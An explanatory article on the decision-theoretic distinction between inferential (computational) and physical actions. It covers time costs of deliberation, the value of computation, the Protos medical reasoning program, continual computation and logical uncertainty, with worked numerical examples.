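# Inferential and Physical Actions: Why Thinking Costs an Agent Something Even When It Changes Nothing Outside

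## What is the difference between an inferential action and a physical action?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an inferential action is a step of computation that changes only the agent's internal state, while a physical action changes the world outside the agent. A chess player performs inferential actions when working out what would follow from a pawn move, and a physical action when pushing the pawn. Most of this vocabulary dates from the 1980s, when researchers were designing robots and medical advice programs that had to produce an answer in time to be useful, and needed a way to account for the time spent finding it.

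### Agents, utility and the default action

An agent is anything we choose to describe by what it perceives and does. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) models the agent's environment separately from its program. The environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's latest action. The program has its own internal state. While the program is deciding what to do, the agent may output a null action, so an outside observer sees only a pause.

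Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. Since an agent can seldom be sure which outcome a choice will lead to, it has to weigh the utilities by their probabilities. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula for the expected utility of a choice c:

EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. P(o | c) is the probability of outcome o if the agent makes choice c, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In this simple model, a rational agent makes the choice with the highest sum.

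Suppose a sorting machine receives an object that is a bolt with probability 0.6 and a nut with probability 0.4. One button sends the object to the bolt bin and another to the nut bin. The right bin has a utility of 10, the wrong bin −10, and letting the object pass 0. The bolt button has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and the nut button has −2. On these estimates, the machine should press the bolt button.

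That choice is the machine's default action, the physical action it would take if it stopped thinking now. Choosing a default can require little thought. The simulated delivery robot in Boddy and Dean's *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (1989) could travel between addresses without a planned path by tracking the direction of its destination and working its way around obstacles. Planning could make the route more direct, but the robot always had an action it could take without planning.

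### What each kind of action changes

Schut and Wooldridge, describing Boddy and Dean's framework, define inferential actions as "purely computational" and physical actions as those that change the state of the external world "and may require some computation". An action that requires computation can therefore still be physical. For example, a robot arm needs a good deal of computation to close its gripper on a part, but closing the gripper is a physical action because it moves the part.

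Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald divided actions into computational and external ones. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011), a paper on searching for solutions to constraint puzzles, expresses their scheme in symbols. The agent has a set of actions it can take in the world, A₁, A₂ and so on, and a set of deliberation steps, S₁, S₂ and so on. At any moment, one of the A's has the highest expected utility given the agent's current probabilities. Before committing to that action, the agent may perform some of the S's. Each of these can change the probabilities, and a different A may then have the highest expected utility.

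In the sorting machine, an inferential action might be one more comparison between the camera image and a stored template. Suppose the comparison lowers the probability of a bolt from 0.6 to 0.2. The bolt button is now worth −6 and the nut button 6, so the default action switches from pressing the bolt button to pressing the nut button. The comparison has changed the probability in the machine's memory but has done nothing to the object. Pressing the nut button, by contrast, sends the object to the nut bin, where it stays whatever the machine computes later.

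*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the general form of an inferential action. An agent has a belief state b, which determines how much it expects each action to be worth. A computation c takes it to a new belief state b′ with probability P(b′ | c). The transition is probabilistic because the agent cannot know a computation's result before running it. In Russell and Subramanian's model, a physical action takes the environment from one state to the next in the same way. Mathematically, both kinds of action are therefore state transitions, and they differ in whether the agent's beliefs or the environment changes.

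Authors differ on which estimates a computation revises. The sorting machine's computation revises probabilities, since the machine has the value of each bin on file and is unsure only of the object. According to Liu's (1999) summary of a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, Russell and Wefald assumed instead that the agent can predict the outcome of every external action and lacks only its utility. Chess fits that assumption well, because a player can be certain what the board will look like after a pawn moves but quite uncertain how good that position is. In both cases, the computation changes the expected utilities without changing the world.

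Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, distinguishes externally directed actions, such as opening a door, from internally directed ones, such as writing data to a memory location or strengthening a connection between two nerve cells. Sezener reserves the word "computation" for internal actions that might help the agent choose better, and adds that they are valuable only through the actions they change. *Learning to select computations* (2017) builds this dependence into a formal model of thinking, in which the agent collects a reward from the world only when it stops deliberating and acts. Each computation before then brings only a penalty, mainly for the delay, which can be large even when the computation is otherwise harmless.

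Reasoning can be object-level or metalevel, and both kinds consist of inferential actions because both are computation. Object-level reasoning is about things in the world, such as which opening move to play. Metalevel reasoning is about the reasoning itself. Schut and Wooldridge's example is deciding whether the opening move is worth deliberating about at all. Metalevel reasoning is usually called metareasoning, and it means choosing which computations to perform and when to stop. The sources use these terms loosely. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, for example, applies "meta-level" to the deliberation steps themselves and "base-level" to actions in the world.

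### The robot at the conveyor belt

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, computer scientists at Brown University, give a clear example of both kinds of action in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). A robot stands beside a moving conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and behind it someone puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object and react to it after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt.

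The robot's inferential action is classifying the object. This requires heavy computation on an image, and the longer the robot spends on the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Dean and Boddy count classifying among the robot's "inferential tasks", along with working out the order in which to assemble parts. The physical action is the robot's reaction, which has two versions in their example. In one, the robot pushes a button that directs the object into a bin, which takes almost no time. In the other, it reaches out, grasps the object and fits it to others, and how long that takes depends on many things.

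The analysis and the reaction share a single interval. Suppose an object is in view for five seconds. If the reaction is a button press, the robot can analyse the image for almost all five, but if it is a two-second reach, the analysis has to end after three. A second object on the belt leaves less time for each image, because Dean and Boddy give the robot one processor for all its deliberation.

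Their notation makes the division of labour exact. They write γ(c, δ) for the reaction that the robot judges best for event c after deliberating for a time δ. What the robot gains is then

utility(c, γ(c, δ))

Deliberation enters this expression only as an amount of time, δ. Only the resulting reaction has a utility. Dean and Boddy also include a null reaction, which takes no time and has a utility of zero. So a robot still refining its classification when the object drops off the end of the belt scores zero for that object, however accurate the classification had become.

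### Why classical decision theory has no place for thinking

The formula for expected utility takes its inputs as given. Someone or something has to list the outcomes, estimate the probabilities and add up the products, but the formula has no term for that work. The options c are buttons, chess moves or medical treatments, and don't include doing the calculation more carefully.

Eric Horvitz, then a researcher in medical computing at Stanford, made this complaint in his 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. He observed that classical applications of the theory rely, without saying so, on having enough computing power to find the best action. That assumption fails badly in medicine. A program that diagnoses by probability theory can store its knowledge as a belief network, a graph of how the probability of one thing depends on another. Medical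 problems often call for tangled networks, and exact calculation on those can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. A doctor with a patient in intensive care may have to act long before such a calculation ends.

Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has so far. No such agent exists in any nontrivial environment, because selecting an action takes computation, and computation takes time. They also consider a weaker standard, calculative rationality, which an agent meets if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started. A chess program can meet this standard and still be useless, because it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move.

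In fairness to the classical theory, Schut and Wooldridge point out that its makers intended it as a tool for analysing models of decisions, not as a design for a machine. It has been very successful as such a tool. Economists have used it to forecast and to design markets, and could prove theorems by assuming agents that calculate perfectly. The theory describes what to decide but not how to work it out. That gap matters only when someone has to write the program that chooses the action, because the program must do the calculating.

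Adding "think some more" to the list of options does not fix this by itself. An ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion its information supports, so more computation would not change its estimates, and the option would be worthless to it. Inferential actions can be worth choosing only if the theory allows for an agent whose estimates might change with more computation.

### Where the distinction came from

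The economist Herbert Simon studied decision-makers with limited time and limited ability to calculate from the early 1950s. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a standard set in advance. Russell and Subramanian judged that satisficing described real decision-makers well but never became a general method for designing artificial ones.

The statistician I. J. Good stayed closer to expected utility. Good published a paper on rational decisions in 1952, but later authors cite a 1971 text for the division of rationality into two types. Type I is the classical kind, and Type II is, in Good's words, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". One of Good's applications was a chess program. Its inferential actions are expansions of the game tree, each of which adds positions that could follow from one already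 considered, and its physical action is the move. Russell and Subramanian take Type II rationality to mean that no other combination of deliberation and resulting action open to the agent would have left it better off. The decision analyst James Matheson addressed a related question in the 1968 paper *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*.

The idea that a step of reasoning is itself an action came to artificial intelligence by a different route. In *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Doyle (1980) proposed treating reasoning as "a species of action", so that a program could decide which inferences to draw in the way it decides what else to do. Facts usually come without instructions about what to infer from them, and earlier work had shown that a program that simply draws conclusions from a stock of facts soon faces a hopeless search. This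 problem motivated Doyle much more than deadlines did. Doyle's program made decisions by weighing arguments for and against, rather than by maximising expected utility. The thesis deals mostly with inferential actions and leaves aside how the program would get sensors and limbs.

The two lines of work met between 1987 and 1991. Horvitz split the value of running a program into an object-related part, such as a better choice of treatment, and an inference-related part, such as the harm caused by the delay. Horvitz also defined an action as "an irrevocable allocation of valuable resources", which covers a second of computation as well as a surgical operation. Dean and Boddy's conveyor belt followed in 1988. In work published from 1989 to 1991, Russell and Wefald treated the two kinds of action as options in a single choice. At each moment, the agent either takes its default action or performs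 one of the computations available to it.

Researchers still start from that menu. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies it to a world model, a learned simulator that a planner uses to predict the results of candidate actions. The system can refine its prediction for each step up to four times. The paper penalizes each refinement and values it only by how much it improves the planner's results. Such a system only imagines the actions it is considering, so everything it does before it issues a command is inferential.

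## Why does a computation that leaves the world alone still cost something?

A computation changes nothing outside the agent, but it takes time, and other things happen in that time. It also uses electricity and memory, and occupies a processor that could have worked on another problem. An agent that ignored all this would keep computing as long as there was any chance of a better answer.

### What an agent gives up by computing

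Much of the loss comes from changes in the agent's surroundings while it thinks, as when an object leaves the conveyor belt before the robot reacts. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, trace the losses from delay to competition for limited resources, a patient's worsening condition, and poor coordination among people who decide independently. For example, a traveller who spends an hour comparing flights may find that someone else has bought the last seat.

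Delay also makes observations stale. Schut and Wooldridge use the example of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by carrying tiles to holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. An agent can plan a route to a hole that is excellent for the grid as it stood when planning began, then arrive to find that the hole has gone.

An hour's delay can do great harm or none, depending on when it comes. In a Stanford dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), Horvitz describes several patterns. Under "urgency", the harm grows with every moment of delay, as with a leaking pipe. Under a "deadline", delay does no harm until a set time, after which the answer is worthless or the agent incurs a fixed penalty. "Delayed urgency" combines the two, as in a car park that is free for the first hour and charges for every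 minute after it. The agent may also be unsure when a deadline will fall and have only a probability for each possible time.

Occupying the processor is a separate source of loss, because problems compete for it, as two objects on the robot's belt do. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, argues that an agent should drop its current problem when the expected gain from preparing for future problems exceeds what it would lose by leaving the current one unfinished. If finishing would add 5 points of utility and the freed time would add 8 to later work, the agent should switch. But if the agent will have enough spare time later to prepare for everything anyway, switching gains nothing. The loss from occupying the processor for a minute can therefore range from almost nothing, when it would otherwise be idle, to a large amount when other problems need it.

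The remaining costs are energy, memory and money. As Horvitz notes, memory that an operating system assigns to one procedure is unavailable to the others. An agent that rents its processors pays for them whether or not its computation changes anything outside. The electricity ends up as heat, which slightly affects the surroundings, but the simple model includes only the cost of the electricity.

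### Separating the worth of an answer from the cost of finding it

To compare these costs with the benefit of a better answer, an agent needs both on one scale. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, develop the split that Horvitz had proposed two years earlier. They call the overall value of the agent's situation its comprehensive utility, u_c. It depends on two components:

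- the object-level utility, u_o, which is the value of the answer or the state of the world, leaving aside what it took to get there
- the inference-related cost, u_i, which covers the delay, memory and other resources that the reasoning used up

The expected value of computation, or EVC, is the change in comprehensive utility that the agent expects from spending more resources:

EVC(r′) = Σ u_c(v′, r′) × p(v′ | r′) − u_c(v, r)

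Here v stands for the qualities of the present answer and r for the resources used so far. The primed letters stand for the same things after more computation. The sum runs over the possible improved answers, weighted by their probabilities, because the agent can't be sure how much the answer will improve.

If the cost simply subtracts from the worth of the answer, the formula reduces to a difference between two changes:

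EVC(r′) = [Σ u_o(v′) × p(v′ | r′) − u_o(v)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)]

One of Horvitz's examples is a librarian sorting a file of people with overdue books. A half-sorted file is already useful if it picks out the worst offenders. Suppose the file is worth 40 points now and would be worth 70 on average after another minute of sorting, while the accumulated cost would rise from 5 to 15. The extra minute has an EVC of 30 − 10 = 20, so the librarian should keep sorting.

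Subtracting a fixed loss for delay is a simplification that fails when delay shrinks an outcome in proportion to its value. A delay that destroys a tenth of the value takes 8 points from an outcome worth 80 but only 2 from an outcome worth 20. The loss then depends on how good the answer is, so the agent has to use the general formula. Some of the medical examples in this literature have proportional losses.

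### Why the cost can depend on time alone

*Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) reduces the cost to a single number that depends only on how long the computation takes. Schut and Wooldridge explain the derivation using the example of a company director whose default action is to cut spending. A computer simulation, which takes a week to run, might show that closing some factories would be better.

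Call the simulation S, the default action α, and the action the director takes after the simulation α_S. The net value of the simulation is the utility of acting on its result a week from now, minus the utility of taking the default action today:

V(S) = U(α_S, S) − U(α)

In this notation, U(A, S) is the utility of taking an action A once S has finished. It mixes how good the action is with how late it comes. Russell and Wefald separate these by defining the intrinsic utility U_I(A), which is what the action would be worth if the agent took it immediately. The difference is the cost of having waited:

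U(A, S) = U_I(A) − C(A, S)

So far, the cost C depends on both the action A and the computation S. If we assume that waiting costs the same whichever action the agent finally takes, C(A, S) becomes C(S). Subtracting the same amount from every action's value doesn't change how the actions rank, so the action that would be best today is still best next week. Liu, summarising the version in Russell and Wefald's book, introduces this assumption with the word "ideally".

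The last step uses the definition of an inferential action. A simulation running on the director's computer has no influence on events outside it. During the week, customers, competitors and workers do exactly what they would have done if the computer had been switched off. Two different simulations that each take a week therefore delay the director by the same amount in the same world, and they cost the same. So C(S) depends only on the length of S, written |S|, and Russell and Wefald call it the time cost, TC:

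V(S) = [U_I(α_S) − U_I(α)] − TC(|S|)

The net value of a computation S is its benefit minus its time cost, or V(S) = benefit(S) − TC(|S|). Suppose cutting spending is worth 50 points, closing factories is worth 70, and a week's delay loses 8. If the simulation leads the director to close factories instead of cutting spending, its net value is 70 − 50 − 8 = 12. The director doesn't know the result beforehand and has to estimate the expected benefit, which requires further theory.

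This result depends on several assumptions. The agent must act as soon as the computation ends, without starting another, and it can't respond to events while the computation runs. The computation must not affect outside events, and the delay must reduce the value of every action by the same amount. The formula also counts only time. A simulation on one rented processor and a simulation on a thousand have the same time cost if both take a week, although the second is far more expensive. Horvitz and his colleagues allow for this by making u_i depend on a list of resources, which makes the formula more complicated.

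The assumption of equal losses is the easiest to break. Suppose the factories are worth closing only because a buyer has made a good offer for the land, and the offer lapses in three days. Closing them is worth 70 today but 40 in a week, while cutting spending is worth 50 on either date. Waiting a week lowers the value of closing the factories by 30 and leaves the value of cutting spending unchanged, so no single number can serve as TC(|S|) for both actions. If the simulation compares the actions as of today, it will correctly show that closing the factories is better by 20 points. But a director who acts on that result a week later gets 40 points instead of the 50 from cutting spending. To avoid this mistake, the director has to compare what the actions will be worth on the day of acting.

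### A patient who may need a ventilator

The same difficulty arises more gradually in emergency medicine. Horvitz and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. A mechanical ventilator could save her if her breathing is failing, but if it isn't, putting her on one may leave her dependent on it for a long time, and she may catch pneumonia in hospital. A computer program has her symptoms, but computing the probability of respiratory failure from a large belief network takes time.

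Some invented utilities make the arithmetic easy:

| | Respiratory failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 80 | 70 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.5 that the patient is in failure. Treating her now is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75, and leaving her untreated is worth 50, so the default action is to treat. Suppose also that a complete analysis of her symptoms would settle whether she is in failure. If the doctors had that answer immediately, they would treat her if she was in failure and leave her alone if she wasn't, which is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100 = 90. An instant answer would therefore gain 15 points over the default action.

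The answer is not instant, however. If she is in failure, every minute without treatment takes 2 points off the value of treating her. If she isn't, waiting does her no harm. An answer after t minutes is then worth

0.5 × (80 − 2t) + 0.5 × 100 = 90 − t

Treating immediately is worth 75 points, so the complete analysis is worth running only if it takes less than 15 minutes. It gains 5 points if it takes ten minutes and loses 5 if it takes twenty.

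In Russell and Wefald's terms, the benefit is 15 and the time cost is t. This cost is an average over a patient in failure, who loses 2t, and a patient not in failure, who loses nothing. If the probability of failure were 0.8, treating now would be worth 78 and a complete answer 84 − 1.6t. The benefit would fall to 6 points and each minute would reduce it by 1.6 points instead of 1, so the complete answer would be worth waiting for only if it took less than four minutes. The expected cost of the same delay in the same hospital therefore depends on the agent's beliefs.

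Waiting also changes how sure the doctors need to be before they treat. If p is the probability of failure, treating after t minutes is worth p(80 − 2t) + 70(1 − p), and not treating is worth 100(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 30 / (110 − 2t)

This is the treatment threshold. Above it the doctors should use the ventilator, and below it they should not. As treatment loses its power to help, the threshold rises:

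| Minutes elapsed | Value of treating a patient in failure | Value of a complete answer, starting from p = 0.5 | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 50 | 75 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 30 | 65 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 |

A patient whose probability of failure is 0.4 starts well above the threshold of 0.27, so treatment is the better choice, at 74 points against 60 for leaving her alone. If the program computes for 20 minutes and ends with the same probability, the threshold will have risen above 0.4 and treatment will be worth only 58 points, so the recommendation reverses. The delay lowers the value of treatment by 16 points but does not change the value of leaving her alone, so Russell and Wefald's single time cost does not apply here.

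Horvitz and Rutledge get real utilities of this kind by asking a decision-maker to imagine an instant cure that might kill the patient painlessly. The utility of being treated at time t is 1 minus the largest risk of death that the person would accept in exchange for the cure. If someone would accept a risk of at most 20%, the utility is 0.8. Asking again for later times shows how fast the utility falls. They measure the fall in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. A loss of 2 points (0.02) a minute is 20,000 micromorts a minute.

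The expert in Horvitz's dissertation assigned a utility of 1.0 to leaving a healthy patient alone, 0.7 to treating a healthy patient, 0.4 to immediately treating a patient in failure, and 0.05 to leaving a patient in failure untreated. With these utilities, the threshold starts at about 0.46.

### What happened when a program weighed the delay

Horvitz and his colleagues built a program called Protos to make this trade-off while calculating. They tested it mainly on networks that described emergencies in intensive care. One network, ALARM, had 37 nodes, each representing something like blood pressure or a blocked breathing tube. Protos broke the calculation into simpler subproblems and solved the most informative ones first. After each one, it had upper and lower bounds on the probability it was calculating, and the gap between them narrowed as it went on.

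In a typical run that Horvitz and colleagues report, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer running at 17 megahertz. It was down to about a quarter after 72 seconds, so the early subproblems accounted for most of the narrowing. The program could also use this regularity to predict how much the next stretch of computing would narrow the bounds.

Before each step, Protos estimated whether narrower bounds would be worth the delay. If not, it stopped and recommended the action that was best at the midpoint of the current bounds. It could also stop once both bounds were on the same side of the treatment threshold, because finishing the calculation could not change the recommendation at that moment.

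Horvitz and Rutledge tried the program on a patient who might have a life-threatening respiratory problem. Protos computed for 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous treatment. They then let it finish the calculation, and the exact probability supported the same choice. When they reduced the penalty for delay, Protos computed for 40 seconds, by which time the upper bound had dropped below the threshold.

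Their second patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, or a shortage of blood. The usual treatment for heart failure removes fluid from the body, while a patient short of blood needs more fluid, so the wrong choice could be fatal. Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treating for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure in the model, which made the value of treating heart failure decay eight times as fast. This time Protos recommended the same treatment after 30 seconds, before the bounds had determined which treatment was better.

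In other runs the program stopped even earlier. Horvitz reports that it solved six of 108 subproblems in one case, and in another it solved one and stopped after nine seconds. A slower method that gives usable partial answers can therefore be worth more than a faster one that gives nothing until it finishes.

The medical evidence is thin, though. The cases were simulated, their utilities came from an emergency physician, and Horvitz acknowledged assuming higher stakes and faster losses than most medical situations involve. In the more urgent heart case, treatment lost over a third of its value in a minute. Horvitz and Rutledge also point out that other algorithms could solve these networks exactly in less time than Protos's method needed to finish. The runs are good evidence of how the best stopping time depends on the harm from delay, but they don't show how often a doctor would need to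 cut a calculation short.

Less obviously, Horvitz and Rutledge found that a faster loss of value sometimes made Protos compute for longer. The invented ventilator example shows how. Suppose that after ten minutes the program has narrowed the probability of failure to between 0.30 and 0.50. If delay caused no loss, the threshold would still be 0.27, below both bounds, and the program could stop and recommend treatment. With a loss of 2 points a minute, the threshold has risen to 0.33, which is between the bounds, so the choice is still open and further computing may be worthwhile. As the bounds narrow, the rising threshold can stay between them for some time.

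They also found that a small change in how utilities decay could change the recommended action. A program like Protos therefore needs good estimates of how quickly utilities fall with delay as well as good medical knowledge, because a wrong rate can lead it to recommend the wrong action even when its probabilities are right.

### When thinking costs almost nothing

Schut and Wooldridge call an environment static if it cannot change while the agent deliberates. A crossword in an old newspaper is static, and someone solving it for pleasure loses nothing by putting it down for a week. The time cost is zero, so V(S) equals the benefit, and any computation that might improve the answer is worth running unless the processor or the electricity has a better use. In a tournament chess game, the player's clock runs even while the pieces stay where they are, so thinking has a time cost.

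An agent in a changing world can also compute between problems, when nobody is waiting for an answer and delay does no harm. Horvitz defines idle time as the period from when a system finishes or suspends one problem until the next one arrives. At the time of the 2001 paper, computers spent much of their time idle, with long gaps between bursts of work. Horvitz proposed using these gaps to work on problems that might come next, and called this continual computation.

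The difficulty is choosing what to work on. Suppose the aim is to keep the next user waiting for as short a time as possible. Without preparation, the expected wait is the sum of each problem's solving time multiplied by its probability:

expected wait = Σ p(i) × t(i)

Each second of advance work on problem i shortens t(i) by one second and so reduces the expected wait by p(i) seconds. Horvitz concludes that the system should finish the most probable problem first, then the next most probable, however long each one takes.

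For example, a system has 30 seconds before the next request. There is a 70% chance that the request will be for a report that takes 60 seconds to prepare, and a 30% chance that it will be for a chart that takes 10. Spending all 30 seconds on the report reduces the expected wait by 0.7 × 30 = 21 seconds. Finishing the chart first and spending the remaining 20 seconds on the report reduces it by only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 seconds. Starting the report is useful even though the system can't finish it before the request arrives, because a user who asks for it will wait 30 seconds instead of 60.

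If some delays matter more than others, the system should multiply each probability by the harm done by a second's delay. If waiting for the chart is five times as bad as waiting for the report, the chart scores 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the report scores 0.7, so the chart goes first. This rule assumes that each extra second of waiting does the same harm. With a deadline, the last second saved may matter more than all the others, and the system may have to search for the best schedule.

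Idle time also makes it worth improving an answer further than the agent would under pressure. Suppose each second of work on a problem helps less than the one before, and the agent loses 1 point for each second of delay after the problem arrives. Suppose also that an agent starting when the problem arrives does best to compute for 20 seconds. If it has already done 12 seconds of that work in idle time, it loses 12 fewer points. After the problem arrives, working beyond the twentieth second would lose more points through delay than it gained. In idle time that extra work causes no delay, and if the problem does arrive, the agent has a better answer than would have been worth computing then.

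Computing during idle time still uses resources. Switching between problems means moving partial results in and out of memory, so Horvitz subtracts a penalty for each switch. Suppose the penalty is 6 points, and the new problem gains value at 5 points a second, against 2 for the old one. Switching is worthwhile only if the agent expects more than two further seconds of idle time. Partial results also take up memory until the agent needs them. When memory runs short, Horvitz suggests keeping the results with the highest expected value per unit of memory. The agent may later have to recompute some of the discarded answers while someone waits.

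## How can a computation be worth anything if it brings in no new evidence?

An agent that works out a digit of π makes no new observation. The digit follows from the definition of π, which the agent already knew. According to standard probability theory, the agent should therefore have been certain of the digit beforehand and could learn nothing by working it out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows where this conclusion comes from. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability don't allow the first to be more probable than the second. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly, must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience,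 which means being certain of everything that follows logically from what one knows.

The requirement leads to useless advice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can either take a sure payment of 0.6 or receive the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory recommends calculating the digit and choosing it if it is a 1, but probably no computer could do that calculation. If nobody can predict the digit better than by tossing a coin, the agent should surely take the 0.6, yet the theory cannot recommend that.

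### Being unsure of what one could work out

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. In empirical uncertainty, we don't know the computer's input, for example because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and we can learn how the coin landed only by observation. In logical uncertainty, we know both the input and the program but haven't had time to work out the result, which we can do by thought alone.

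Most agents have both kinds. Sezener gives the example of a robot preparing to hit a tennis ball. It can reduce its uncertainty by watching the ball for longer, or by running its model of the ball's flight further ahead from the measurements it already has.

I. J. Good recognized in 1950 that fully coherent probabilities require logical omniscience. He proposed instead letting probabilities change through thinking alone, as the sorting machine's probabilities did when it compared its image with a template. He later called these "dynamic" probabilities.

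In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the axioms to allow for this. The usual axioms require an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, while Hacking's version requires this only for the truths the agent knows. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit may give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7, but must move to 0 or 1 once it has the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probability to use beforehand, since the weaker axioms permit 0.9 as well as 0.1.

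### Treating the result as an unknown quantity

An agent that can be unsure of a computation's result can value the computation the way it values information. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, explained in 1966 how to decide what information is worth before seeing it. The agent works out what it would do after each possible answer, averages the values of those actions, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of the action it would take without the information. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the use of this method for computation to a 1968 paper by Matheson and to Good's work on chess from the same year.

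Hay and colleagues treat the utility of each action and the result of each computation as random variables that may be correlated. If μᵢ is the expected utility of action i now, and μᵢ(e) is its expected utility after the computation gives result e, the computation's value before costs is

Σ P(e) × maxᵢ μᵢ(e) − maxᵢ μᵢ

The bet on π could instead use a digit that the agent is able to calculate. The agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely, so the digit is worth 0.5 and by default it takes the sure 0.6. If the agent calculates the digit first, it will choose the digit when it is a 1 and the 0.6 otherwise. That is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the sure 0.6, so the calculation is worth 0.2.

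If the sure payment were 1, the same calculation would be worth nothing. The agent would learn just as much about π, but it would take the sure payment whatever the digit was. A partial calculation can be worth nothing for the same reason. If it would move the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to either 0.45 or 0.55, the agent would still take the sure payment of 0.6, because both probabilities are below 0.6. If it would move the probability to 0.2 or 0.8 instead, then half of the time the agent would choose the payment that depends on the digit, and the calculation would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.1.

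If the same action is best whatever the result, its average value after the computation equals its value now, so the formula gives zero. A computation done just before acting therefore has value only if some possible result would change the action. An earlier computation may also be worth doing because of what it makes possible later.

Howard's method also gives an upper limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that if each computation lowers the agent's utility by c, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the bet, knowing the digit is worth 0.2, so if each computation lowers utility by 0.01, the best policy performs at most 20 computations on average.

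### Beliefs about a belief the agent has not reached

Calculating a digit settles what it is, but many computations end with a probability. Horvitz and colleagues write φ for the probability that the agent would reach if it had time to finish computing. In the ventilator case, φ is the probability of respiratory failure that the full calculation would give. Until the calculation finishes, the agent has only a probability distribution over the possible values of φ, written p(φ).

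The sorting machine scores 10 for pressing the right button and −10 for pressing the wrong one. Suppose it considers a full analysis of the image equally likely to give a probability φ of 0.9 or 0.3 that the object is a bolt. If the machine has to act immediately, it should use the mean of φ, which is 0.6. Pressing the bolt button would be worth 8 if φ were 0.9 and −4 if φ were 0.3. The average is 2, the same as the button's value at a probability of 0.6.

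The spread of φ matters when the machine decides whether to keep computing. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of perfect computation as the gain from learning φ instantly and at no cost:

EVPC = Σ p(φ) × max u(D, φ) − max u(D, ⟨φ⟩)

Here u(D, φ) is the expected utility of decision D when the probability is φ, each maximum is over the possible decisions, and ⟨φ⟩ is the mean of φ. The machine would press the bolt button at φ = 0.9, for an expected utility of 8, and the nut button at φ = 0.3, for an expected utility of 4. Its EVPC is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 4.

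If φ could only be 0.55 or 0.65, the mean would still be 0.6, but the machine would press the bolt button in either case, so the EVPC would be zero. Two machines that would take the same action now can therefore differ in how much they should expect to gain from further computation.

Perfect computation is also worth less than perfect information. If the machine knew for certain what the object was, it would always score 10, a gain of 8. Finishing the analysis gives it 4 of those points, and it can get the rest only from new evidence, such as a picture from another angle.

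A real computation usually stops before it reaches φ. It leaves the agent with a narrower distribution, whose mean is the new probability to act on. To value another minute of computing, the agent therefore needs a belief about where that mean will be after that minute. Horvitz and colleagues express this belief as a probability distribution over future probability distributions, which an agent can estimate from how the same procedure behaved on earlier problems.

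For a program like Protos, which has only an upper and a lower bound on φ, every value between the bounds is treated as equally likely, so the mean is the midpoint. If the sorting machine's bounds are 0.4 and 0.8, its EVPC is 0.5. Once the bounds narrow to 0.5 and 0.7, its EVPC is zero.

### Why free computation should not hurt

If a computation costs nothing, can doing it ever make the agent worse off? Let q(a) be the agent's present estimate of the utility of action a, and let Q(a) be its estimate after the computation, which it doesn't know yet. Assume that for every action, the present estimate equals the expected value of the later one:

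q(a) = E[Q(a)]

Call the default action d. After the computation, the agent will choose the action with the highest Q(a). Since d is still available, this highest estimate is at least Q(d), whatever the result. Taking expectations gives

E[max Q(a)] ≥ E[Q(d)] = q(d)

The agent therefore expects to finish with an action it values at least as highly as the default. It expects a gain if there is any chance that another action will rank higher after the computation.

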